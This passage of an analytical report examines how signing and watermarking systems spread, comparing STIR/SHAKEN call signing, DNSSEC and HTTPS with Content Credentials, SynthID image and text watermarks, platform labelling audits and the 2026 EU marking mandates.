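Mahler and Rogers found that German banks held back from new telecommunications services mainly because too few others had them, which suggests that organisations, too, respond to the number of other adopters. They add that adoption depends on how many others a potential adopter *believes* have already adopted. A bank that underestimates this number may stay out of a service that would already be worth joining. The same could happen with watermarks, because rivals have no reason to follow a provider that marks its text without announcing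 it.

### Signed telephone calls

Fraudsters often fake the number that appears on the recipient's phone. American phone companies try to prevent this with STIR/SHAKEN, a set of call-signing standards that closely resembles Content Credentials. According to *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, the company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed record. This record contains the caller's number, the company's own name, and a grade of A, B or C for how much the company knows about its customer and the customer's right to use the number. The record travels with the call through any companies in between. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or warn the recipient.

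The record can travel only over networks that use internet technology. If a company along the route still uses older equipment, the record is lost and the call arrives unsigned. Content Credentials are lost in a similar way when a platform strips the metadata from an uploaded photograph.

In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress made call signing compulsory by 30 June 2021. Small companies got an extension to June 2023, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025). The FCC later moved that date up by a year for small companies that rely on other companies' connections, because it considered them a likely source of illegal robocalls. But the Act exempts older networks for as long as they can't carry the signatures, so the mandate doesn't cover the part of the chain where signatures disappear.

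The FCC also requires phone companies to refuse calls from any company not listed in its Robocall Mitigation Database, so an unlisted company can't get its customers' calls through. AI regulators have no comparable way to cut off a provider that doesn't mark its output.

By the end of 2025, more than 1,900 companies were authorised to sign calls, according to STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the system. More than 550 of them joined that year, compared with just over 100 in 2024. The surge followed an FCC (2025) order that required companies to sign with their own digital certificates instead of a contractor's by 18 September. Most of the newcomers joined between June and the end of September. Membership fees are unlikely to have kept many companies out, since the smallest companies pay only $450 a year, but replacing old network equipment costs far more.

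Signed calls did not increase as soon as more companies were authorised. The best evidence on arriving calls comes from TransNexus, a company that sells call-signing software and collects data from hundreds of phone companies that use it. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) showed the share of calls arriving signed at its lowest in 18 months, just as the new rule took effect. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) showed that the share had risen to a record high.

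Figures collected closer to where calls start cover only some calls. TNS (2026), which analyses call traffic, reports separate figures for calls between the seven largest carriers and for calls between smaller ones. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* covers suspicious calls that investigators traced to the company where they started.

| Calls | Period | Share signed |
|---|---|---|
| Between the largest carriers | 2025 | 85% |
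| Between smaller carriers | 2025 | 17.5% |
| Suspicious calls, signed at the origin | 2025 | 65% |
| Arriving at TransNexus' customers | September 2025 | 38.0% |
| Arriving at TransNexus' customers | August 2026 | 54.8% |

These figures come from different samples, so subtracting one from another doesn't show how many signatures are lost in transit. The August figure is also puzzling, because the shares of calls graded A, B and C add up to only 47.5 percent. Even so, five years after the main deadline, only about half of calls arrive with a signature.

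One likely reason the surge in membership didn't help at once is that contractors were already signing many of the newcomers' calls, so for these companies the new rule changed whose certificate was on the calls without changing how many were signed. Old equipment is another obstacle. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) attributes the wide gap between large and small carriers to the small carriers' slower move to internet technology. In TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, a summary of responses to an FCC consultation, eight respondents name older networks along a call's route as a weakness of the system.

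The largest carriers do much better because they can keep a signature intact between their networks, as publishers can with credentials on their own sites. A mandate that covers every company on the busiest routes may therefore do more good than one that covers most companies on every route.

### What half the calls can tell a listener

TransNexus' figures also help test the earlier calculations about missing marks. In August 2026, robocalls made up 1.6 percent of A-grade calls, 7.8 percent of C-grade calls, and 3.2 percent of all calls. These figures imply that about 3.5 percent of unsigned calls were robocalls, so a missing signature barely raised the chance that a call was one. Blocking every unsigned call would have cut off about 45 percent of all calls, and more than 95 percent of those blocked would not have been robocalls.

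The presence of a signature is more useful, but companies can misuse the grades, which then resemble token watermarks. TransNexus found that the ten authorised companies with the highest proportions of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71 percent of the calls they signed.

A dishonest grade still comes with the name of the company that gave it. STI-GA says this speeds up tracing illegal calls. Tracing doesn't depend on everyone else signing, so partial adoption can help investigators even when recipients learn almost nothing from a missing signature.

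Punishing companies has been harder than identifying them. In December 2024, the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 non-compliant registrations from its database. STI-GA found that only 52 of them might belong to companies authorised to sign calls, and by the end of 2025 seven companies faced losing their authorisation as a result. Some companies had quickly registered again, and others had a second registration under an affiliate's name.

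Regulators have also had to police exemptions. FCC staff found 338 registrations that claimed an exemption for companies unable to get the credentials needed to sign calls. Of these, 272 gave a reason that belongs to a different exemption, for companies that don't control the necessary network equipment. In May 2026, the FCC proposed abolishing the credentials exemption and setting stricter requirements for each grade. Only Congress can abolish the exemption for older networks.

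STIR/SHAKEN shows that a mandate can get a measure started without making it self-sustaining. Registrations jumped when the FCC changed the rules, and the agency is still closing loopholes. Phone companies pay to sign calls, but this mostly protects other companies' customers, so they have limited reason to do more than the law requires.

### Signed web addresses

When someone types a web address, their computer looks it up in the Domain Name System, a directory that gives the numerical address of the right server. An attacker who forges the directory's answer can send the person to a fake site. The security standard DNSSEC prevents this by adding digital signatures to the directory. For example.com, the operators of the directory's top level vouch for .com, the operator of .com vouches for example.com, and the site's owner signs its own entries. The user's software, or the internet provider's,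 then has to check the signatures.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, explain why few groups wanted to be the first to adopt DNSSEC. Site owners gain little from signing their domain records if nobody checks the signatures, and users gain little from software that checks them if few sites sign. For the organisations that run domains such as .com, full adoption could double or triple the network capacity needed to answer queries, with no obvious immediate benefit. The companies that sell domain names had little reason to support DNSSEC until customers asked for it, and few customers knew it existed.

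In a discussion on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2005), one contributor explained that SSH, a tool for controlling a distant computer securely, needs only the two computers at either end to cooperate, while DNSSEC also needs third parties such as the operator of .com. An organisation can install SSH on its own machines and get nearly all the benefit immediately. SSH was also easy to switch to, because its commands worked much like the ones it replaced.

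DNSSEC took more than a decade and several revisions to develop, according to Yang, Osterweil and colleagues in *Deploying Cryptography in Internet-Scale Systems*. The top level of the directory was signed in 2010 and .com in 2011, but *Retrofitting Security into Network Protocols* (2014) still found adoption limited and often faulty, more than 15 years after the first standard. By the mid-2020s, fewer than one in ten .com names were signed, compared with more than half of names under the Netherlands' .nl, whose operator had offered a discount for signed names. The Dutch case suggests that reluctance to pay for a distant benefit held DNSSEC back more than technical difficulty did.

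### Secure web pages

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. It dates from the mid-1990s and also spread slowly at first. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 of the certificates that sites need for HTTPS, when .com alone had 40 million registered names. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000 and was a nuisance to install. Visa and Mastercard required online shops to use HTTPS, which made it common among shops and banks, but other sites did not follow.

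In December 2015, a non-profit called Let's Encrypt began giving anyone free HTTPS certificates, with software that could install and renew them automatically. Google then put pressure on sites that still lacked HTTPS by having its Chrome browser mark their pages as "Not secure". This applied from January 2017 to pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and from July 2018 to all pages without HTTPS. HTTPS use had grown slowly for two decades, but its share of page loads in Firefox rose from about 40 percent at the end of 2015 to about 80 percent in early 2020.

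Free certificates and warnings probably don't explain all of the growth in HTTPS use. Google's search engine had slightly favoured HTTPS sites since 2014, and reports of mass surveillance in 2013 had made encryption a higher priority. Browser makers also restricted some new features, including a faster way to load pages, to sites with HTTPS. These changes overlapped, so the overall figures can't show how much each contributed.

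### Why one spread and the other didn't

Ozment and Schechter describe six ways to start adoption of a measure when early adopters would otherwise lose out. A government can require everyone to adopt it, or only some groups, such as its own agencies. Early adopters can receive subsidies or agree to start together. The measure's designers can also bundle it with something people already want, or make it useful inside a single organisation.

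HTTPS had several of these advantages. Browsers already supported it, so a site that switched protected its visitors immediately, even if no other site switched. Free certificates then cut the cost, and sites that switched could use the new browser features. A site that adopted DNSSEC alone gained much less, because most of its visitors' software didn't check the signatures.

Ozment and Schechter expected a partial government mandate, bundling and subsidised software to be enough for DNSSEC to spread among those who would benefit from it, though they were unsure how quickly. Twenty years later, this looks too optimistic. They hoped, for example, that websites would use DNSSEC to publish a trustworthy notice that browsers should always use HTTPS. Browser makers found another solution, which included building a list of such sites into the browser, so website owners lost one reason to adopt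 DNSSEC. Bundling a measure with something people want only helps if they can't easily get that thing another way.

The timing of the browser warnings also matters. A missing signature, like a missing watermark, proves little while many honest senders haven't adopted the system. Ozment and Schechter point out that recipients will therefore reject unsigned messages only when the added security is worth more to them than the honest messages they would lose.

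Google faced a mild version of this problem with HTTPS. If Chrome had put warnings on every page without it in 2015, users would have seen them on most of the pages they visited and probably learned to ignore them. By July 2018, when Chrome did start marking all such pages, HTTPS was common enough for the warnings to stand out. Free certificates and the benefits to each site had driven most of the adoption, and the warnings then pushed the remaining sites to adopt it too. A gatekeeper such as a browser can put pressure on holdouts by warning users about them, but usually only after most others have adopted.

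Phone companies haven't reached that stage. Nearly half of calls arrive unsigned, so a warning on every unsigned call would be like Chrome's warning in 2015. Platforms would face the same difficulty if they put warnings on photographs without Content Credentials while most real photographs have none.

### What doesn't carry over to AI

A handful of providers produce most AI text, whereas about 1,900 American companies can sign telephone calls and millions of people run websites. This should make adoption easier to start, but the remaining producers of AI text are harder to reach than small phone companies. A carrier can refuse calls from an unregistered company because it knows which company handed it each call. A platform can't do this with text from an unregistered AI model, because an unmarked passage doesn't show which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

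The largest difference is that some users don't want the watermark. A bank wants its customers to see that its calls are genuine, and a shop wants its website to look secure, so both have reason to welcome a signature. Someone who passes off an AI-written essay or product review as their own work has reason to avoid one. Let's Encrypt could speed up adoption by giving site owners for free something many of them already wanted. Free watermarking software would save providers money, but it would not stop them from losing users who object to the watermark.

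Warnings about missing marks would also affect people who did nothing wrong. A site owner could remove Chrome's warning by installing a free certificate, but a student who wrote an essay without AI has no watermark to add, so a warning on every unmarked essay would flag honest students along with cheats. Content Credentials are closer to HTTPS in this respect, at least for photographers and news organisations, who can sign their own work and often want people to know where it came from.

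## Audits: how far marks on images and files reach

Signing a picture helps a photographer or news organisation only if the signature reaches someone who looks at it. Since 2025, several groups have measured steps between an image's creation and its viewing, for both signed records and watermarks. Each group studied a different step with a different sample, so it would be meaningless to multiply their percentages together as in the illustrative chain of signing, preserving, displaying and noticing.

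### How Content Credentials work

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera creates a record, called a manifest, of which device took the picture and when. It also calculates a hash of the image, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single pixel, and adds it to the manifest. It then signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner.

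If an editor crops the picture in a program that supports the same standard, the program adds a second manifest. This one describes the crop, contains a hash of the new version, refers to the camera's manifest and carries the program's signature. The file now has an edit history in which each tool has signed its own step. An image generator writes the same kind of manifest, but records in it that AI made the picture.

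To validate the record, a reader's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then uses the signature to check whether anyone has altered the manifest, and confirms that the certificate is in date and its issuer is on a list of trusted issuers.

Validation can fail for innocent reasons. *C2PA content credentials*, a set of results from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, gives several examples. A website may recompress a picture after someone has signed it, which changes the hash. The certificate may have expired, or a respectable company may be missing from the trust list.

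A valid record shows who signed it and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't show that the picture is truthful, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene. The file stores the record separately from the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't include it.

### How an image watermark works

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the image version works. After a model generates a picture, a separate neural network called the encoder makes changes too small for people to see. A second network, the decoder, looks for those changes and gives the picture a score. If the score is above a set threshold, the detector reports a watermark.

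The changes can also carry a hidden message. The version that Google offers to other companies fits 136 bits, or about 17 letters of text, into a 512-by-512-pixel image. That is enough to identify a company or customer, but not to list a picture's edits.

Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use the same one for all its image models and improve the decoder later without retraining them. Google leaves a few kinds of picture unmarked, such as logos in flat colours, where the mark would be visible.

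DeepMind's researchers tested the partner version against 30 kinds of alteration, including cropping, compression and added noise. They set the threshold so that the decoder would wrongly flag only 0.1 percent of unmarked images. Under the worst alteration, it caught 99.72 percent of marked images, compared with 83.37 percent for the best rival method. When the researchers combined several alterations at full strength, it caught 98.06 percent and the rival caught 55.96 percent. These are Google's own results, and the alterations were ordinary editing, which is an easier test than an attack designed to erase the mark.

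Even a detector this good can't make up for low coverage. In the earlier example with 50 percent coverage, it would only lower the chance that an article with no detected mark is AI-made from 19 percent to 18 percent.

### Why companies now use both

Credentials can hold a detailed history, but they are easy to lose. A watermark survives a screenshot, but it holds very little information and only a matching detector can find it. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, both AI and non-AI content can have Content Credentials, whereas the SynthID watermark marks only what AI has generated or edited. Tarre (2026), in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*, reports that Google extended its use of both systems in May 2026 across products that include Search, Chrome and Pixel phones.

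Software can also use an embedded watermark to recover metadata that a platform has stripped, as Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) explain in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. For example, the watermark might contain a reference number that the software looks up in a database of manifests.

A digital fingerprint can do the same job without changing the picture. Software calculates it from the picture's content and searches a database for a match, much as YouTube does to find copyrighted material. Both methods work only if someone maintains the database and a platform checks it. A company that combines all three is better protected against accidental loss, but still depends on other companies to show its records to anyone.

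### Which generators mark their images

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 image generators chosen from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and from popular models and apps on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They made at least two pictures with each. One prompt asked for a PhD student and the other for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata, Content Credentials and any watermark that had a public detector, and read each company's documentation.

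Rijsbosch and colleagues don't say when they ran these tests, but they consulted many of their online sources between January and March 2025, so the tests probably took place in the first half of that year. The EU's marking rules didn't apply until August 2026, so the results mostly show what companies did voluntarily or in anticipation of the rules.

The audit found some kind of machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 generators, or 38 percent. Its summary describes this watermarking as "adequate", which is too favorable. Eleven of the 19 relied on metadata, which a screenshot removes, and only five of those used the signed C2PA format. The other eight used an invisible watermark, but for five of them it was missing from some of the test pictures.

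| Kind of generator | Tested | Some mark found | Mark missing from some pictures | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Company uses another developer's model and names it | 15 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Company doesn't name the model | 15 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 50 | 19 | 5 | 8 |

Of the 10 companies that had built their own models, 8 marked their pictures, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many of the model builders also run a social network, a search engine or a design platform. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that such companies mark pictures partly to protect their own platforms and training data, which fits the theory that those with the largest private gain act first.

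Marks were often missing when one company used another's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose image models many of the smaller generators used, both provide watermarking software for some of their models. Rijsbosch and colleagues found the software's watermark in six generators whose operators hadn't mentioned it, but couldn't find it in many others built on the same developers' models. They propose that developers build the watermark into the model, so that companies using the model would have to remove the mark rather than add it. A few developers could then change the default for dozens of apps, although someone who downloads an open model could still remove the mark.

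Visible labels were much rarer than hidden marks. Only four generators, or 8 percent, automatically put one on the deepfake picture. Five more added labels that users could remove, in three cases by upgrading from the free version. Including those five would bring the figure to 18 percent. All nine labelled every picture, not just deepfakes.

Among the ten companies with their own models, eight used a hidden mark but only two used a visible label. Rijsbosch and colleagues attribute this to the effect on users, not to cost or technical difficulty. The pattern supports the earlier assumption that providers worry about losing customers who dislike marks, since the companies avoided marks that customers would notice. A small app that sells subscriptions can even benefit from an ugly label, because customers will pay to remove it.

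The 38 percent is a share of generators, not of images. If the large companies that mark their output make most of the world's AI images, the share of images that are marked could be far above 38 percent. Rijsbosch and colleagues may also have missed private watermarks and may have lost some metadata where a generator had no download button.

### 180 billion marked images and videos

Google's own figures show how much difference one large provider can make. In May 2025, Google's *SynthID Detector* reported that more than 10 billion items had been marked with SynthID. A year later the total was over 100 billion images and videos, and by October 2026 it was over 180 billion, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026). The last increase averages more than half a billion a day.

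These figures show that Google can mark pictures on an enormous scale without waiting for anyone else, because it controls both the generators and the encoder. They don't measure coverage, because there is no reliable count of all AI-made images and videos. Many of the marked items may also never have left the account of the person who made them.

Several other companies now use SynthID. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple due to follow. Google also named the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs as an adopter in May, but Google's public detector did not list ElevenLabs when it opened in October.

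OpenAI's decision matters most for the theory, because OpenAI competes directly with Google. If each had insisted on its own watermark, readers would have needed two detectors and faced two sets of false alarms. By adopting Google's mark, OpenAI made a shared detector possible and made both companies' marks more useful to readers, which is how an interactive innovation is supposed to spread.

### Fifteen images

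IPTC runs a crawler called Metawatch that downloads images from websites and looks for C2PA manifests. In its run of 1 July 2026, it found them in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22 percent. The share had been 0.09 percent on 19 May and 0.22 percent on 15 June.

Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website, and without them the share is about 0.16 percent. The other 11 came from seven news sites in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan, Mauritania, Chad, Cameroon, Japan and Nepal. IPTC's summary doesn't explain how it chose the sites or how many images it took from each, so the result isn't an estimate for the whole web, or even for all news sites. With numbers this small, one editor who uploads a few pictures from ChatGPT can create an apparent trend.

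Most of the credentials on these news sites came from software that makes or edits images. OpenAI had signed six of the images, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker appeared among the signers, although one of the main purposes of Content Credentials is to help photographers prove that their pictures are real. A few camera records may be hidden, because Adobe's signature can sit on top of an earlier one from a camera, and Metawatch doesn't yet look that deeply into the manifests.

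Of the 15 records, 13 were valid. One belonged to an image that had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate. Metawatch can only check records that are still there, so these results don't measure how often records survive publication. If a site strips a manifest completely, the image looks the same as one that nobody signed. The crawl therefore can't show whether the main problem is that photographers don't sign or that publishers' systems remove the signatures.

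If 0.22 percent of the photographs in the earlier example carried a credential, an image without one would have a 30.05 percent chance of being AI-made, compared with 30 percent for images in general. At this level of adoption, a missing credential gives a reader almost no evidence that an image is AI-made.

### One picture, different labels

Social networks strip metadata from many uploads, but some read it first and add their own labels. In March 2026, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested how well they do this. Some results were good. According to IPTC, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models.

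Other combinations of AI company and platform failed, mostly because the companies put the same tag in different parts of the file. IPTC has a standard tag for AI-generated pictures. Meta puts it in the file's ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it inside a signed C2PA manifest. LinkedIn reads the tag in the manifest but not in ordinary metadata, so it recognised all the content from OpenAI and Google and none from Meta. Instagram, which Meta owns, seems to do the opposite. It recognised some of Meta's images, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube all missed.

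Pinterest looks in both places, but it couldn't interpret Google's manifests, which are more complex than OpenAI's and follow a different version of the C2PA standard. It therefore labelled content from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google. LinkedIn and Pinterest tied for the best result in the test, and each failed to recognise content from one of the three companies.

A count of adopters would have missed this problem, because all three AI companies mark their pictures and all three platforms read marks. Yet a picture from Google's generator could carry an AI label on LinkedIn but not on Pinterest. People who are used to seeing labels on both sites might take the unlabelled copy for a photograph. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned that such inconsistent labels could affect trust online in unexpected ways.

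No platform gains by reading one tag and ignoring the other, so free-riding doesn't explain these failures. They are closer to the laboratory naming game, where players only had to match. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the tag in both places. It has an interest in seeing its own tag used, but the advice is sound, because a company that follows it gets more of its pictures labelled without waiting for anyone else to change. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, thinks the platforms could also fix their side quickly but haven't made it a priority.

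The audit tested content that Indicator knew was made with well-known AI tools. It can't show what share of a platform's AI content is labeled, because much of that content comes from generators that don't mark their output or loses its metadata before it is uploaded. It also doesn't measure whether people notice the labels.

### Checking a suspicious picture

Readers who see no label can try to check a picture themselves. Since 2 August 2026, laws in the EU and California have pushed AI companies to offer public detectors for their own output. That month, Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video evidence, looked for these detectors and tested the ones they found.

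The audit covered 13 companies whose products, based on estimates of web traffic, had enough users to fall under the Californian law. The list included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, smaller image companies such as Midjourney, two makers of AI avatars, two audio companies and TikTok. It left out Anthropic, whose models don't make realistic images or videos.

Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests. Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator.

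The six detectors may be better than their result suggests, because missing a single image was enough to lose a perfect score. A detector that catches 95 percent of marked images would catch all of them in a set of 20 only about 36 percent of the time. The headline result therefore doesn't distinguish a good detector from a useless one, but it does show that a negative result from the right company's detector doesn't rule out that the company's generator made the image.

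People also have to find the right detector. In August 2026 that could mean trying all six, and there was still no way to check for the output of the other seven companies. The shortage of detectors therefore limits the value of the marks that companies already add.

Google partly solved this problem two months later. Kohli (2026) announced on 7 October, in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, that anyone can now use a single website to look for marks from Google and its partners. Until then, according to Simons, Google's Gemini app could recognise only SynthID marks from Google's own tools, and OpenAI's checker could recognise only those from OpenAI's tools. Indicator and WITNESS ran their tests before the website opened to the public, so their results don't cover it.

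The new website covers only four companies, and its front page carries the warning that it "is not a general AI detector". Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, notes that a negative result may mean that the picture came from another company's model or that heavy editing has damaged the mark. Users have to log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, a requirement Simons criticises because it shuts out people who have none.

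Google also limits the number of checks a user can make each day and bans automated bulk checking. These limits make it harder to probe the detector for ways around it, but they also rule out the counting method that Susser and colleagues recommend, which can take thousands of checks. For now, Google is much better placed to use that method than anyone outside the company.

Google marks far more images and videos than people check. Kitson (2026), in *Google's AI content detector now available to the public*, reports that the checking tools in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle over a million requests a day. At the recent pace of marking, that is about one check for every 500 or 600 newly marked images and videos. People may have little reason to check most of them, and a single check by a journalist can inform thousands of readers. But marks will help ordinary viewers only if platforms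 do most of the checking for them.

### Six thousand members

By contrast, C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. The basis of that figure is unclear. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, a review by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an allied group that promotes the standard, also reports more than 6,000 members in the group's own community, but doesn't claim that all of them have a working product. The two organisations may be counting largely the same members and describing them differently.

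Even if all 6,000 do have live applications, an audit could still find credentials in just 15 of 6,845 images. A membership count treats a freelance designer and a camera manufacturer as equal. Members can also make credentials an option that few customers turn on, or offer them in only one of many products. And some publishers and platforms, including some coalition members, strip or ignore the record in files that members have signed.

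Something similar happened with signed telephone calls, where a surge of new members in 2025 didn't at first raise the share of calls that arrived signed. In both cases the number of participants is easy to count and announce, but whether signatures arrive depends on every company along the route.

The Content Authenticity Initiative responds in its review that it is following a deliberate path from open standards to software and only then to visible benefits for society. It concedes that the public is coming to understand credentials "little by little". It cites advances in 2025, including support for credentials in Google's Pixel 10 phone and a professional Sony video camera, and a new C2PA programme to certify that products handle credentials consistently. Such a programme could eventually fix the kind of mismatch that caused Pinterest to miss Google's records.

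This is a reasonable defence against anyone who expected quick results. People replace phones and cameras only every few years, so the share of signed photographs would rise slowly even if every new device signed by default. HTTPS also started slowly before it spread to most of the web, but DNSSEC still hasn't caught on among .com sites, despite years of having the infrastructure in place. Credentials could follow either path, even with their infrastructure built. Repeated crawls of the same websites would be better evidence. If the initiative is right, the share of images with a credential should rise steadily over the next few years, and camera makers should start to appear among the signers.

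The most recent advance among platforms came in July 2026, when TikTok, already a C2PA member, joined its steering committee. By then TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026). That total combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and labels added by creators, so the share due to credentials alone can't be determined from it.

C2PA expects TikTok's experience to speed up adoption but hasn't reported any measured effect yet. TikTok's committee seat gives it a say in the technical standard, which might make later versions easier for platforms to read. The seat doesn't oblige TikTok to preserve or display the records in uploaded files. Meta has had a seat on the same committee since 2024, but Instagram still did not seem to read Content Credentials in March 2026.

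## A natural experiment: text watermarks and the mandates of 2026

Text is harder to mark than pictures. A picture file can hold a signed record, and its pixels can hide a watermark, but when someone copies a paragraph into an email, only the words carry over, so any signal has to be in the choice of words. In 2022, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a way to do this. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic marked its models' text until a European law required it in 2026.

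### A knockout between words

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Language models produce tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 200 tokens make about 150 English words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and without a watermark, the software picks one at random in line with those probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", it might pick "overcast" or "grey", and the choice would matter to few readers.

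SynthID-Text changes only how the software makes that random pick, by running a knockout tournament between candidate words. In a small version with four candidates, the software first draws four words using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can be drawn more than once. Suppose it draws "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". It then combines a secret key with the last few words of the text to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for each round. The scores look random to anyone without the key.

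In the first round, "overcast" scores 1 and the other words score 0. "Overcast" beats the first "grey", while the second "grey" ties with "windy" and the software breaks the tie at random, picking "windy". The final uses fresh scores. If "overcast" gets 1 and "windy" gets 0, the next word is "overcast". Different preceding words would give different scores, and "grey" might win. As Raschka explains, the pattern appears only when the software repeats this at many positions.

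The law firm ArentFox Schiff's guide, *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, objects that the model will sometimes use a less precise word because the watermark favours it. That can happen in a single knockout, but an ordinary random pick also sometimes produces the second-best word, and the knockout does so no more often when averaged over all possible scores.

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recalculates the scores and counts the 1s. About half the scores in ordinary text are 1, and in marked text the share is higher, because words that score 1 tend to win. Take a knockout with a single round between two candidates. If they are different words, the winner scores 1 unless both scored 0, which makes it three times in four. If they are the same word, there is nothing to choose, and the score is 1 half the time. If these two cases are equally common, the share of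 1s in marked text is

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625

or 62.5 percent. In a short passage, luck alone can easily produce that many. In a long one it almost never does. If the detector may wrongly flag only 1 percent of human-written passages, it catches roughly these shares of marked ones:

| Length of passage | Marked passages caught |
|---|---|
| 50 words | 28% |
| 100 words | 57% |
| 200 words | 89% |
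| 400 words | Over 99% |

Real systems run more rounds, so these figures aren't forecasts for any product. When only one word fits, as in much computer code, every candidate is the same and the knockout adds no watermark.

### OpenAI's unreleased detector

In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a text watermark but was not using it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024), the system had been ready for about a year and was reportedly 99.9 percent effective on long enough texts.

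Two surveys from April 2023 help explain the delay. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned, supporters of a tool for detecting AI text outnumbered opponents four to one. But when the company surveyed ChatGPT users, 69 percent thought such a tool would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark.

The Decoder's summary leaves out a condition on that last answer. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes the *Journal* as saying that users would cut back if ChatGPT "deployed watermarks and a rival didn't". The technology site BGR reports the same condition. OpenAI had therefore measured the loss from being the only provider to mark its text, which is the loss that keeps providers from starting in the five-provider game. The figure doesn't measure how many people would have cut back if every rival had marked its text too. It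 also records only what people said they would do, and fewer might actually have cut back.

Willison concluded that with several capable models available, marking was both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI raised other objections, which would hold even if every provider marked its text. It said that people could easily remove the mark by translating the text or having another model rewrite it, and that detection might be unfair to people who use ChatGPT to improve their writing in a second language.

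OpenAI's staff still wanted a plan by autumn 2024 for influencing public opinion and legislation, and feared for the company's "credibility as responsible actors" without one. A company willing to watermark its text only if its rivals do has good reason to want a law requiring it, but a company hoping for a weak law would also want to influence legislation.

### Google starts without a law

Google began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024 and met little protest. During testing, it served a watermarked model to some Gemini users, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference from those for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make the answers worse, but not that people accept watermarking, because users were rating the answers and not the policy.

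Few people outside Google could check a text for Gemini's watermark, so it posed little threat to anyone who wanted to pass off Gemini's output as their own. This may explain the muted reaction better than public enthusiasm for watermarks does.

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't follow Google in watermarking text, even though Google is one of the largest providers and had published its method. Either they would have adopted watermarks only after more than one large competitor had, which means their adoption thresholds were higher, or they preferred not to watermark regardless of what Google did. Their behaviour before 2026 fits both explanations.

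### A date for everyone

The EU's AI Act gave providers a common deadline. The Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* explains that the Act's marking duty, in Article 50(2), covers text as well as images, audio and video. New models had to comply from 2 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that providers had until 2 December to bring older ones into line.

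The Act does not prescribe a method. The voluntary Code of Practice adds some detail, and ArentFox Schiff says it requires marks on generated text longer than 200 tokens. Companies have the same legal duty whether or not they sign the code, but signing gives them an agreed way to show that they comply. Those that don't sign must find their own.

The European Commission counted about 190 signatories to the code at the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for those who publish AI content, so 56 had signed both. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the providers' section, but so did Lufthansa, Barcelona's provincial council and companies that sell marking or detection tools. The count of 103 is therefore a poor measure of how much AI text carries a mark.

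Some large developers are missing from the list, including xAI (which makes Grok), Amazon, Apple, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi). The best open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, both came from companies that hadn't signed. These companies may still mark their output, and the law applies to whatever they offer in the EU. But a user who wants unmarked text will probably look first at providers that haven't promised to mark it.

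### California and China

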